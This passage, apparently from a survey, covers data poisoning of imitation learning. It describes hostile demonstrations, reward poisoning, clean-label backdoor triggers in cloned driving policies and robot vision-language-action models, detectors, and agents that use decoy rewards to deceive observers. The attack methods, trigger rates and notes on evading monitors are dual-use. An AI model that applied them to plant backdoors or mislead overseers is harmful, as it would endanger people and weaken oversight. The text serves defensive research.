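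In CliffWorld, the new policy earned about 16 when all the data came from the expert. Making 10% of the trajectories hostile did about as much harm as making 50% of them random. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), a conference poster on these experiments, puts the loss from 10% hostile data at about 10. That is far above the 2.3 in the table, but the thesis's plots show a loss this large only when ε approaches 10, where the limit is 23.

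The results suggest that retraining mostly didn't push losses past the limit, though it could have. When all the data were hostile and ε was 10, the return fell to around −80, nearly 100 below the expert's. Making 10% of the data hostile reduced the return by about 10, roughly a tenth as much. Alipanah also found that the losses often grew linearly with δ, as the formula predicts. A policy that always took the action that looked best would more likely have changed abruptly at some threshold. Perhaps the new policies kept some of the randomness in the data, or perhaps the threshold varied so much between repetitions that the average looked smooth.

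The harm, which Alipanah calls disproportionate, is large compared with the harm from random data but roughly proportional to the number of hostile trajectories. If 10% hostile data does as much harm as 50% random data, each hostile trajectory does about five times as much harm as a random one. The thesis's introduction gives a lower figure, up to three times the harm for the same share of data. The gap between hostile and random data widened as ε grew, because only the attacker could use the extra freedom.

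Hostile data did less damage in Four Rooms. It still did more harm than random data, but the difference was smaller, and returns fell sharply only at high values of δ and ε. Alipanah suggests three reasons: the world has more cells, a few bad steps make up less of its longer trajectories, and its penalties are milder. The experiments can't separate these reasons because the two worlds differ in all three ways. But the milder rewards alone make the limit about eight times lower for the same δ and ε, which may account for most of the difference between the worlds. Even in Four Rooms, returns fell below −70 with ε = 30 and only hostile data.

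### How different a "similar" demonstration can be

The thesis describes the hostile data as statistically indistinguishable from the expert's. Even at ε = 1, this is hard to accept in CliffWorld. Suppose an attacker spends 0.9 fewer steps at the goal than the expert, on average, and 0.9 more in the cliff, divided evenly among its five cells. The distance is

√(0.9² + 5 × 0.18²) ≈ 0.99,

so the plan satisfies the limit, if the agent's possible movements allow it. It costs 18 points. Almost one step in ten is now in the cliff, and anyone who watched a few of these trajectories would notice.

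The choice of distance helps the attacker. Alipanah chose Euclidean distance because it favors many small changes, which should be harder to spot than a few large ones. If the attacker used only one cliff cell, ε = 1 would allow about 0.7 steps there instead of 0.9. But a person checking the data would care about how often the agent enters the cliff, not which part of it. The distance also counts a harmless detour as much as a fall.

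Larger values of ε barely constrain the attacker. The expert's return of 16 implies two or three steps at the goal and six or seven on the way there. A demonstrator who spent all nine steps after the start in the cliff, divided evenly among its cells, would be only about 5.3 away from the expert, so an ε of 10 rules out almost nothing. The most dramatic results in CliffWorld come from this range, and they show what obviously bad demonstrations can do if nobody inspects them. Alipanah and Pant report that an attacker that closely imitates the expert's features does little harm, even when it supplies much of the data.

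The limit also applies only to averages, so an attacker could behave like the expert in nine trajectories and go straight into the cliff in the tenth. A company that examined each trajectory would find the tenth, even though the average looked acceptable.

### Looking for clusters

Alipanah made a first attempt at detecting hostile trajectories without labels, using a variational autoencoder. This neural network compresses each trajectory into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the trajectory's actions from that list. If hostile trajectories differ in structure from the others, their lists should form separate clusters.

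In Four Rooms, the expert's trajectories formed one cluster, and the hostile ones lay farther from it as ε increased. In CliffWorld, the two kinds overlapped, and the expert's own trajectories split into several small groups. Hostile trajectories were therefore harder to detect in CliffWorld, where the attack was also more dangerous.

The clear result in Four Rooms also calls for caution. The tests used ε from 5 to 300, but two trajectories of 50 steps from the same start can't be more than about 69 apart, so the three largest values imposed no limit. Alipanah colored the plots by the true source of each trajectory, whereas a company would have to decide which cluster was hostile. If most of the data are honest, it could reasonably guess that the largest cluster is honest, but honest people who know an unusual route would form a small cluster too. Alipanah reports no error rates and concludes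 that designing IRL algorithms to resist hostile data would be better than relying on a filter.

One defense Alipanah proposes is to learn several reward functions from different parts of the data and follow their consensus. Its success would depend heavily on how the company divides the data. If the company divided 1,000 trajectories at random into ten parts, each part would contain about 10% hostile data, and all ten reward functions would err in the same direction. If ten people had supplied 100 trajectories each and the company kept each person's together, a single saboteur could corrupt only one reward function.

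### From small grids to larger systems

The experiments cover two small grids and one algorithm. The optimization becomes computationally demanding as the number of states grows, and Alipanah considers it infeasible for large or continuous state spaces with current methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning and Bayesian IRL may respond differently to the same data. The formula for the loss would still hold for any method that matches the mixed features exactly, but these experiments don't show how closely other methods match them in practice.

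The most generous assumption about the attacker is that it has full knowledge. Someone who uploads driving records may know the roads well, but not the company's features or the other drivers' records. Such an attacker could still do some damage, since even random trajectories lowered returns. In CliffWorld, a vague idea of the reward might be enough, because anyone can guess that falling off a cliff is bad. Planning an attack that stays within a small ε is harder, because it requires knowing exactly how the expert behaves.

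### When an attacker can poison rewards

A related paper, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), examines when an attack is possible. The attacker changes the rewards that a reinforcement learner receives, as a dishonest rater might, to make the learner adopt a particular target policy. The size of the attack is the sum of all the changes it makes to the rewards.

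A problem is attackable if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks toward zero. The theory covers linear problems, in which the rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear in known features.

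Their test looks for false reward weights that satisfy three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, its action looks better than every other action by at least some gap.
2. The rewards for the target policy's own actions stay the same.
3. The length of the weight vector is at most the square root of the number of features.

The problem is attackable if and only if the largest achievable gap is positive. The second condition keeps the total amount of interference small. The attacker interferes only when the learner departs from the target policy, and a no-regret learner does this less and less often as it learns from the false rewards.

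Suppose the attacker wants the learner to take South, and the only feature is the number of lanes, which is two for North and one for South. The attacker must leave South's reward unchanged, which fixes the reward per lane, so North still looks better and the attack fails. If each road instead has its own feature, the attacker can lower North's reward without changing South's, and the attack succeeds. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call problems like the first intrinsically robust, because they resist small attacks even when the learning algorithm has no defenses.

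This differs from Alipanah's result, where the harm is proportional to the hostile share. A reinforcement learner collects its own data, so once it believes that North is bad, it stops going there and gets hardly any evidence to the contrary. The attacker can then stop interfering. In Alipanah's setting, honest demonstrators keep taking North whatever the learner believes, and their trips continue to count against the hostile ones.

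The 2026 paper also covers an attacker who doesn't know the environment and has to estimate it. Under several further conditions, the total cost of the attack grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. If T grows 10,000-fold, the total cost grows about 1,000-fold, so the cost per episode falls to about a tenth. Not knowing the environment raises the cost of this attack but doesn't prevent it, which suggests that attacks on demonstrations may not require full knowledge either.

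To test the theory on nonlinear tasks, the researchers trained neural networks to find features that make the tasks approximately linear. The tasks were making the HalfCheetah robot run, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pendulum upright. The target policies made the robot run backward, the car climb the opposite hill and the pendulum stay horizontal. Each training run produced different features, so the test classified some versions of the same task as attackable and others as robust.

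| Task | Attack reached its goal when the test predicted success | Attack missed its goal when the test predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted robustness well, but the attack still succeeded against 7% to 12% of the versions classified as robust. Robustness depends as much on the features as on the task, and the researchers do not guarantee that it carries over to the original environment.

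An engineer might therefore choose features that an attacker can't exploit. If each road's features are the same in clear weather and fog, no false weights can make North look better in one and South in the other, so an attack aimed only at fog fails the test. But this would also discard honest evidence about fog, as pooling all the trips does.

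## Hidden triggers in cloned driving behavior

An attacker with access to the stored data can corrupt a cloned policy without driving badly or falsifying a reward. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, altered only some of the expert's recorded camera images and left every action unchanged. Policies cloned from this data drove normally until a particular mark appeared in the image, and then they accelerated. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor and the mark that sets it off a trigger.

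This is a clean-label attack, meaning that every training example still has the correct label, which here is the expert's action. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to an example and also changes its label. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) notes that changed labels can reveal an attack because they no longer match the image.

### How a mark becomes a reason to accelerate

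A cloned policy learns whatever helps it predict the demonstrator's action, whether or not the demonstrator paid attention to it. Suppose an attacker marks some of the images in which the expert accelerated, and no others. In a simplified model of the policy,

log-odds of accelerating = evidence from the road + w × (1 if the mark is present, otherwise 0).

Each marked image increases w during training, because the expert accelerated there and a larger w makes acceleration more likely. The mark never appears with another action, so no image decreases w, and it keeps growing until training stops. Suppose it reaches 7. At a sharp bend where the policy would otherwise accelerate with probability 1%, the mark raises the log-odds of acceleration from −4.6 to 2.4 and the probability to 92%. Without the mark, the last term is zero and the policy's action depends only on the road.

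The same can happen on the two roads without any hostile drivers. Suppose the company stores a photograph with each of the 90 honest drivers' trips, and a contractor adds a small mark to 5% of the photographs from clear-weather trips by South. These 32 trips are ordinary slips, so the contamination fraction δ is zero. The trip counts are also unchanged, so an IRL learner that uses only roads and weather still infers that North is better by about 1. A policy cloned from the photographs takes North on 89% of unmarked clear days, but every marked photograph in its training data comes from a trip by South.

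### The Car Racing experiments

Kalra and colleagues tested the attack in Car Racing, a computer game with five actions: accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right and do nothing. The expert was a program they trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker can edit the dataset but cannot control training or inspect the policy's internal workings. While the car is driving, the attacker can see the probability the policy assigns to each action and insert the trigger into the camera image a limited number of times.

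The last assumption is strong, since someone who controls a car's camera feed could do harm without a backdoor, for example by blanking the image. A backdoor adds more danger if an ordinary object can trigger it. Kalra and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

The researchers varied the share of acceleration images that carried a small red patch from 0% to 100%. Marking 5% of them, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the policy accelerate nearly every time the patch appeared. In a separate comparison of ten training runs, policies trained with the patch accelerated 96% of the time when it appeared, against 31% for policies trained without a patch. In ordinary driving, the average reward was 839 for policies trained with the red patch and 841 for those trained without it, a difference of about one standard error. When the same share of images carried a patch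 of fixed random noise, which is harder to notice, policies accelerated 80% of the time when that patch appeared and had an average reward of 837.

Ordinary reward stayed high until the attacker had marked 70–80% of the acceleration images, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that so many marks made training unstable. A simpler explanation may be that when every acceleration image has a mark, no unmarked image shows the expert accelerating, so the policy learns not to accelerate unless it sees a mark. Either way, marking a small share of the images is enough, and it is harder to detect than marking a large share.

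The effect on driving depended on when the trigger appeared. The table shows average rewards over 100 runs, with up to 100 triggers per run.

| Patch | No trigger | Random moments | Chosen moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

Acceleration images make up about 46% of the data, so many randomly timed triggers probably told the car to do what it was about to do anyway. The chosen moments were those at which the policy was almost certain of some other action, as it might be when turning into a sharp bend. A wrong action there can take the car off the track, where covariate shift makes further errors likely. (The paper's discussion describes these as moments of high uncertainty, but the method selects the opposite.)

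A minority of disastrous runs probably accounts for most of the average of −4,732, since its standard error of 1,179 over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of almost 12,000. The noise patch had a much weaker effect, but with chosen timing it still reduced the policy's reward by about a third.

### Why ordinary checks miss it

Scoring or ranking demonstrations by quality can't expose the marked images, because their actions are correct and the laps they come from succeed. Methods that discard a dishonest minority of demonstrators wouldn't help, because there is no such minority here. Under a corruption budget that counts false actions, the data would have no corruption.

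Testing the policy won't reveal the backdoor if the trigger is absent from the test. Engineers often check how well a policy predicts the expert's actions on held-out data. If they split the data after the attack, the held-out part also contains marked images, in which the mark correctly predicts acceleration, so the backdoor may even improve the score slightly. Asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, would weaken the association only if the mark appeared during the learner's practice drives.

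Inspecting the images can reveal the attack. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that a human reviewer or a simple color filter could spot the red patch. The noise patch is less conspicuous, but it gave near-perfect control only when it appeared on 20–25% of the acceleration images.

### An honest demonstrator and an honest data supply

A company could vet every driver, find that all of them meant well, and still train a compromised policy. Other people may store, compress, label, merge and publish the recordings before training, and vetting the drivers doesn't show whether those people mean well. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) describes this risk in open-source robotics, where volunteers contribute to shared datasets and one malicious contributor can poison the data for everyone.

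The contractor who marks the photographs deceives the learner in the sense that requires false evidence, because an altered photograph misrepresents what the driver saw. But he is not a deceptive demonstrator, since he provides no demonstrations. An inquiry into the demonstrator's intent therefore also has to consider the intent of everyone else who could have changed the record.

The company could expose the contractor by comparing the training photographs with the drivers' own copies, or by using cameras that digitally sign each image. Neither method would catch a contributor who puts a real object in front of the camera before recording.

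### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, showed that physical objects can act as triggers for these models. Human operators recorded demonstrations in which a simulated robot arm ignored its instruction and moved a box with a toxic warning label to one side of the table. These demonstrations made up 10% of the training data. When the box was in view, the models π0 and OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 97.0% and 58.4% of runs, respectively. Neither model did worse on average when the box was absent.

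The attacker doesn't need access to the model and could just publish the dataset. But unlike the expert in Car Racing, these demonstrators acted on the attacker's behalf. A reviewer who compared the recordings with the instructions could see that the arm was doing the wrong task.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested two commercial robot arms running a policy that uses images but no instructions. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the data, so that the arm would drop the item it was lifting if an ordinary workshop object was in view. The attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs, and the arms completed 37 of 40 normal runs. A conventional safety monitor that checks speeds, forces and joint limits can miss such an attack, because dropping a screw is a physically valid movement.

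*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result with little poisoned data. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the model completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered runs, averaged over four models and four sets of simulated tasks. In the setting they studied most closely, it did so in 86.4% of triggered runs and still succeeded in 95.2% of normal runs. On a real arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered runs and failed its own in 72. However, this attacker also trains the model and designs the trigger to suit it, a much stronger position than Zhou and colleagues assume.

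Huang and colleagues tested their own version of Zhou and colleagues' attack with 1% of the data poisoned. In triggered runs, the robots completed the attacker's task only about 13% of the time but failed their own task about 80% of the time. Making a robot fail therefore takes much less poisoned data than making it carry out a different task.

| Work | Poisoned share | Who has to be dishonest | Success with the trigger |
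|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | 2.3% of images | Someone who handles the data | Accelerates on 96% of marked images |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10% of demonstrations | The demonstrators | Attacker's task in 97% of runs (π0) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% of demonstrations | Someone who handles the data | Drops the item in 90% of runs |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% of demonstrations | Whoever trains the model | Attacker's task in 78% of runs |

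### Defenses

One defense is to look for poisoned examples before or during training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes methods that filter out unusual images, and others that isolate examples the model learns unusually fast and then train it to forget them. The second approach may work poorly on driving data, since a model also quickly learns ordinary behavior such as accelerating on an empty straight. Kalra and colleagues left defenses to future work.

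Further training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor. In Huang and colleagues' main setting, 5,000 extra training steps lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and blurring the camera images lowered it to 72.6%. The simplified model of the mark suggests that extra training has little effect because clean images contain no mark, so training on them does not change w.

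Removing the trigger from the image can work better than retraining the policy on clean data. Zhang and colleagues' defense erases suspicious objects from parts of the scene that the task doesn't need before the image reaches the policy. With the trigger present, the robot arm completed its sorting task in all five trials with this defense and in none of five after retraining. An attacker could respond by putting the trigger on an object the robot has to handle.

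*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small region of the image whose removal returns the model's internal activity to normal, then fills that region in. This reduced the success rate of BadVLA, an attack that makes robots fail, from 100% to 7.0% on average. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs images without the trigger, and tests the method on several kinds of robot.

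Another 2026 method, *TMT*, instead raises an alarm when a model's internal activity differs from its activity in trusted runs. Its developers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others.

| Attack | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues' attack | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA, which makes the robot open its gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

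These are the best results on unfamiliar tasks among the detectors compared. Fu and colleagues' detector also caught every BadVLA run, but it caught only 18% of runs under Zhou and colleagues' attack and raised false alarms in half of the normal runs. A robot that competently carries out the wrong task is harder to recognize than one that moves erratically.

TMT's detector chooses which part of the model to watch after it has caught a triggered run on a familiar task, and its reported figures depend on that choice. A defender may therefore have to get through a first attack before the detector performs as reported. False alarms also matter more when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained Zhou and colleagues' trigger, only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

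The TMT paper also describes a repair that trains models to act the same way with and without the trigger. With the trigger present, success on the original tasks rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. The repair needs matching images with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger is.

A robot interrupted halfway through a task also needs something safe to do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, retrained a model to stay still, and keep hold of anything in its gripper, in the situations shown in the poisoned demonstrations. Retraining cut the success rate of the attacker's task from 87.5% of runs to zero, and the robot dropped nothing. Several rival methods also stopped the attack completely, but some of them caused accidents such as dropped objects in 22.5% to 40% of runs. The method requires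 that someone has identified the poisoned demonstrations. Anyone who could do that before training would leave them out, so the method is mainly useful for a model already trained on them.

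## Agents that hide their goals from an observer

A forest ranger patrols where the animals are, so poachers who watch her for long enough could use IRL to find out which areas she values. She is a demonstrator who only wants to keep her reward function secret from the poachers, whereas people who teach or misreport want to steer what a learner does, and saboteurs want to corrupt its training set. She also has to keep doing her job, which limits what she can hide.

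To deliberately mislead poachers, a ranger needs some idea of how they reason. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes an observer by the goals it considers likely at the start, the costs it thinks the agent faces, and how efficient it expects the agent to be, which plays the role of β. The ranger may have to guess all of these.

### Hiding the truth and showing something false

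The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into dissimulation, which hides the truth, and simulation, which shows something false. A ranger dissimulates when she chooses her routes partly at random, and simulates when she regularly patrols an empty valley so that poachers will look for animals there. Both tactics leave her less time with the herds, but Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, show that they differ greatly in how well they hide a reward function from IRL.

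### Why randomness does not hide a goal

An older method, Max Entropy Intentional Randomization (MEIR), makes behavior as unpredictable as it can be while still earning a minimum reward. It solves

maximize H(π), subject to E[r] ≥ E_min,

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, E[r] is its average total reward under the true reward function r, and E_min is the minimum. This looks like good protection, since no other policy that earns as much is harder to predict. Chirra and colleagues prove that it fails against maximum entropy IRL. If the observer knows the policy's occupancy measure, it recovers a reward function that ranks all policies in the true order. This holds for any minimum above what purely random behavior would earn. The proof has four steps:

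1. Put a price λ on the minimum-reward constraint. Because the problem is concave and the constraint linear in the occupancy measure, there is a price at which the MEIR policy also maximizes H(π) + λ × E[r]. The price is positive, since otherwise purely random behavior would be the solution.
2. The MEIR policy is therefore the ordinary maximum entropy policy for the reward function λr.
3. Maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward function r′ whose own maximum entropy policy is the observed one.
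4. So λr and r′ produce the same policy. By a theorem of Skalse and Abate, two reward functions that do this rank all policies in the same order, and multiplying r by a positive number does not change its order.

Suppose a secretive driver on the two roads gets a reward of 1 from North and 0 from South, and requires an average of at least 0.6. The most random policy that achieves this takes North 60% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 2 infers that North is better by ln(60/40) / 2 ≈ 0.2, when the true difference is 1. The observer still ranks the roads correctly, and a poacher or thief needs only that ranking.

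Randomness does delay the observer. The probability that North leads is only 63% after 10 trips, but 97% after 100. Chirra and colleagues also give a bound for limited data, but it is informative only when the demonstrations outnumber the possible policies. Their experiments are therefore better evidence. With just ten demonstrations, an observer using IQ-Learn, a relative of maximum entropy IRL, inferred rewards good enough to train nearly optimal policies, even when the minimum reward was very low.

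Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) withstands an agent's deliberate randomization because it already models noisy choices. Randomizing amounts to choosing a lower β, the parameter for how consistently the agent picks better options, and assuming the wrong β does not change how IRL ranks the options.

### Pursuing a decoy

The alternative that Chirra and colleagues propose, Max Misinformation, replaces randomness with a decoy reward, which they call an anti-reward and write r⁻. It solves

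maximize E[r⁻], subject to E[r] ≥ E_min.

The solution is an optimal policy for λr + r⁻, where λ is again the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. An observer who fits this behavior well learns about the combined reward, which may not rank policies in the same order as r.

One way to build the decoy is to start from a nearly optimal policy π* and set the anti-reward r⁻ = −log π*(action), which gives high rewards to actions that are unlikely under π*. In the paper's small example, an agent can end in one of three states worth 1, 2 and 3. The anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15, which is 6.15 minus twice the true reward, so an agent that pursues the decoy earns only the required minimum of true reward. If the minimum is 2, the agent can always choose the middle state or split its visits equally between the best and the worst. These two policies mislead an observer in different ways but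 score the same on the decoy. Another version builds the decoy by repeatedly rewarding states and actions that an optimal policy would seldom visit.

The tests used four kinds of environment. In Cyber Security, an administrator switches between network configurations to keep attackers out. Frozen Lake is a slippery grid with holes, and Four Rooms is a grid in which each room has its own value. The fourth kind was a set of randomly generated problems with 28 to 40 states. The researchers compared the inferred reward with the true one by correlation and by EPIC distance, which ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. An EPIC distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent, and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. They also trained a policy on the inferred reward and measured the policy's return under the true reward.

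The table gives results for an observer who knew the exact occupancy measure. A good disguise has a low correlation and a high distance. Max Misinformation used the anti-reward based on log π*.

| Environment | MEIR: correlation, distance | Max Misinformation: correlation, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.58, 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.90, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.64 |
| Frozen Lake, 10 × 10 | 0.56, 0.46 | 0.14, 0.65 |
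| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77, 0.29 | 0.05, 0.69 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41, 0.52 | 0.05, 0.69 |
| Cyber Security | 0.09, 0.70 | 0.22, 0.67 |

Chirra and colleagues write that Max Misinformation performed best in every environment, but randomization scored better on both measures in Cyber Security. Even so, policies trained on the rewards inferred from randomized behavior did well in that environment, so a low correlation between inferred and true rewards doesn't prove that the goal is hidden.

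DQFN, which adds noise to an agent's value estimates while it learns, hid the reward almost as well as Max Misinformation. Its correlations were 0.31 on random problems, 0.09 in Four Rooms and 0.11 in Frozen Lake, compared with 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05 for Max Misinformation. Noise can evidently conceal a goal if it is not the kind assumed in IRL. Noise during training probably leaves the finished policy with consistent mistakes, whereas MEIR makes fresh random choices every time. However, users of DQFN cannot set a minimum reward, and the reward DQFN earned varied widely.

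A decoy doesn't always help. When the only choice is between two roads, the minimum reward determines how often the secretive driver takes North. At a minimum of 0.6, Max Misinformation and MEIR produce the same policy, and the observer infers the right order from both. The driver can make South look better only if she accepts less than half the reward she could earn. Larger environments give her more ways to earn the same total.

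Max Misinformation also tends to produce fixed, predictable routes. Poachers who only want to avoid the ranger could clone her behavior without learning her reward. Chirra and colleagues suggest making her less predictable by alternating between several decoys or adding some randomness. Both changes hid the reward about as well as the original method.

### Observers who expect deception

The observers in those comparisons assumed that the agent was not deceiving them. Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who knew that the agent was mixing real and decoy behavior. These observers divided the visited states and actions into clusters, hoping to separate the agent's real interests from its decoys. They then applied IRL to the most visited cluster in Four Rooms and Frozen Lake, and to a random cluster in the other two environments. Both strategies recovered worse rewards than plain IRL.

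This result is surprising, since knowing about the deception ought to help. But choosing the most visited cluster works poorly if the agent earns its minimum reward quickly and spends the rest of its time on decoys. Choosing at random uses no information about the deception except that it exists. Both strategies also discard part of the data, whereas plain IRL uses the decoy behavior together with the real behavior that the minimum reward requires.

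The experiment therefore shows that two simple counter-strategies fail, but each was tested in only two environments. An observer that knew the agent's method and minimum reward could instead model the agent as planning with Max Misinformation. For each candidate reward, it would compute how the agent would disguise that reward, then keep the candidates that lead to the observed behavior. Several candidates might remain, but the observer would no longer confuse the decoy with the goal. The study did not test this approach.

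People can fail to identify an agent's goal even when they know it may be hidden. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 69 participants watched parts of routes on a map and estimated which of three or five places the traveler was heading for. They were told that the traveler might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, their accuracy was close to chance, even for an honest traveler that took the shortest path. Early on, they typically rated some false destination as more likely than the honest traveler's real one, perhaps because they suspected a trick. The study had no unwarned group, so it can't show how much of this came from the warning. Participants were also less accurate than a simple algorithm on honest routes, which suggests that some of their errors had nothing to do with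 suspicion.

### Radar that hides its limits

A different line of work drops the β formula and uses a test from economics. Suppose a shopper buys apples on a day when she could have afforded pears, and pears on another day when apples were cheaper. Her first purchase suggests that she likes apples at least as much as pears, and her second that she prefers pears, so no fixed preference explains both. Afriat's theorem shows that some preference explains a list of purchases exactly when the list contains no such contradiction, including any that appear only when several purchases are compared in a chain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that this revealed preference approach first tests whether behavior is consistent with maximizing some utility function, which methods based on β assume, and then constructs a set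 of possible utility functions.

*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) applies the approach to a radar tracking a hostile target. The target sends interference and records how the radar adapts its signal. It knows that the radar maximizes the strength of its signal relative to interference and noise, but not the budget that limits how much power the radar can put into each part of the signal. To infer this budget, the target looks for budgets under which every observed response was the best one allowed.

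The radar protects itself by exceeding its budget slightly. The true budget normally passes the target's test by some margin, and the radar chooses a fraction η by which to reduce it. It then solves

minimize the total squared budget violation, subject to new margin ≤ (1 − η) × old margin.

The radar hides nothing at η = 0 and reduces the margin to zero at η = 1. In a simulation with 100 rounds, the necessary violation rose with η, and even small violations greatly reduced the margin.

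The guarantee applies only to the margin, not to what the target concludes. For any η below 1, the true budget still passes the test, so a target that keeps every passing budget will keep the true one. It may discard the true budget if it keeps only the best-fitting one. Pattanayak and colleagues also bound the probability that the method fails when the radar has a noisy estimate of what the target is doing. The bound falls as the number of rounds grows, but it approaches 1 as the noise disappears, so it guarantees nothing in that limit.

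A companion paper, *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), hides the radar's utility function instead. The target has noisy measurements and uses a statistical test to decide whether the radar is maximizing any utility function. The radar deliberately sends slightly worse signals so that the target more often wrongly concludes that it is not. Both papers leave the case of a target that knows about the masking to later research.

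### Keeping the cost low

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, limit the reward an agent loses by deceiving. They add a different term to the agent's objective for each of three aims. A weight c sets how much deception matters compared with reward.

| Aim | Added term |
|---|---|
| Diversionary: any false conclusion | + c × (distance from the honest occupancy measure)² |
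| Targeted: one chosen false conclusion | − c × (distance from a decoy occupancy measure)² |
| Equivocal: real and decoy goals look equally likely | − c × (time at real goals − time at decoys)² |

For each aim, the share of the optimal reward lost is provably at most a constant times c, where the constant depends on the environment and the aim. A user can therefore choose the largest c that keeps the loss acceptable. The theorems do not guarantee that an observer will be deceived.

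Kim and colleagues tested the deception in a simulated network under attack. In the main setting, one node was real and four were decoys, and an attacker used IRL to work out which was real. Without deception, the attacker found the real node in at least 99 of 100 runs using a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL.

| Aim | c | Attacker chose the real node | Attacker chose the intended decoy | Reward kept |
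|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 of 100 runs | No particular decoy | 98.0% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 of 100 runs | 64 of 100 runs | 99.99% |

More deception did not always work better. With diversionary deception, the attacker found the real node in every run for c up to 0.3, in no runs at 0.4 and 0.5, and in 42 runs at 0.9. A user who relied on the theorem alone could accept worse performance for the sake of deception and still fail to deceive the attacker.

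The defender probably lost little reward partly because of the setting. The decoy nodes earned only 1% as much as the real one, so changing how it treated them made almost no difference to its total. A ranger who patrols an empty valley to mislead an observer would lose more, because the patrol takes a whole morning away from the herds.

The attackers also didn't know they were facing deception, and Kim and colleagues leave informed attackers to future work. An attacker who knew the defender was advertising a particular decoy could rule out the node IRL picked, raising its chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four. Equivocal deception would reveal much more to an informed attacker. IRL never picked the other three decoys, so the attacker could narrow the search to two nodes and attack both.

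### What the need for reward gives away

An agent that has to reach a particular place cannot hide its destination indefinitely. Liu and colleagues tested agents that kept several destinations plausible or moved in ways that made little sense for any of them. The real destination always became clearer as the agents got closer to it. The less sensible routes were harder to read, but some were more than four times as long as the direct one. In research on deceptive routes, the last deceptive point is the last moment at which a false destination still looks at least as likely as the real one. After it, the agent does best to go straight to its goal. An observer who sees many complete trips can learn the destination from where they end.

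Detours meant to deceive an observer can also use up the time they were supposed to gain. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, had agents carry cargo to a secret destination while a pirate tried to get there first. On grid maps, the pirate caught an honest agent in 64.5% of trials and their best deceptive agent in 54.0%. The gain was small because some detours lowered the pirate's confidence without changing its course, and others led it toward a false destination that lay on the way to the real one.

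Observers who learn from earlier trips are harder to deceive. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that guesses the destination from the first part of each trip, then finds out the true one and updates its model. Methods designed for a single trip soon stopped deceiving it. The paper's method adapts the agent after every trip and learns to anticipate how the observer will change, and it kept deceiving the observer in grid worlds. But it relies on seeing the observer's guess after every trip, and a ranger trying to deceive poachers, for example, is unlikely to find out where they expected her to go.

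When the goal is not a single destination, the minimum reward still limits how often an agent can misbehave. Suppose a situation makes up a share d of a driver's trips, and the better road there is better by g. If she is willing to lose L per trip on average, she can take the worse road in that situation on at most a share

L / (d × g)

of those trips. On the two roads, where g = 1 and nearly all trips are in clear weather, making South the more common choice in clear weather costs about 0.5 per trip. In fog, which is rare, taking South every time costs an honest driver only about 0.007. A driver who keeps 99% of the best possible reward can therefore completely reverse her apparent preference in fog. A low average cost, like those in the network experiment, is compatible with successful deception about anything that rarely comes up.

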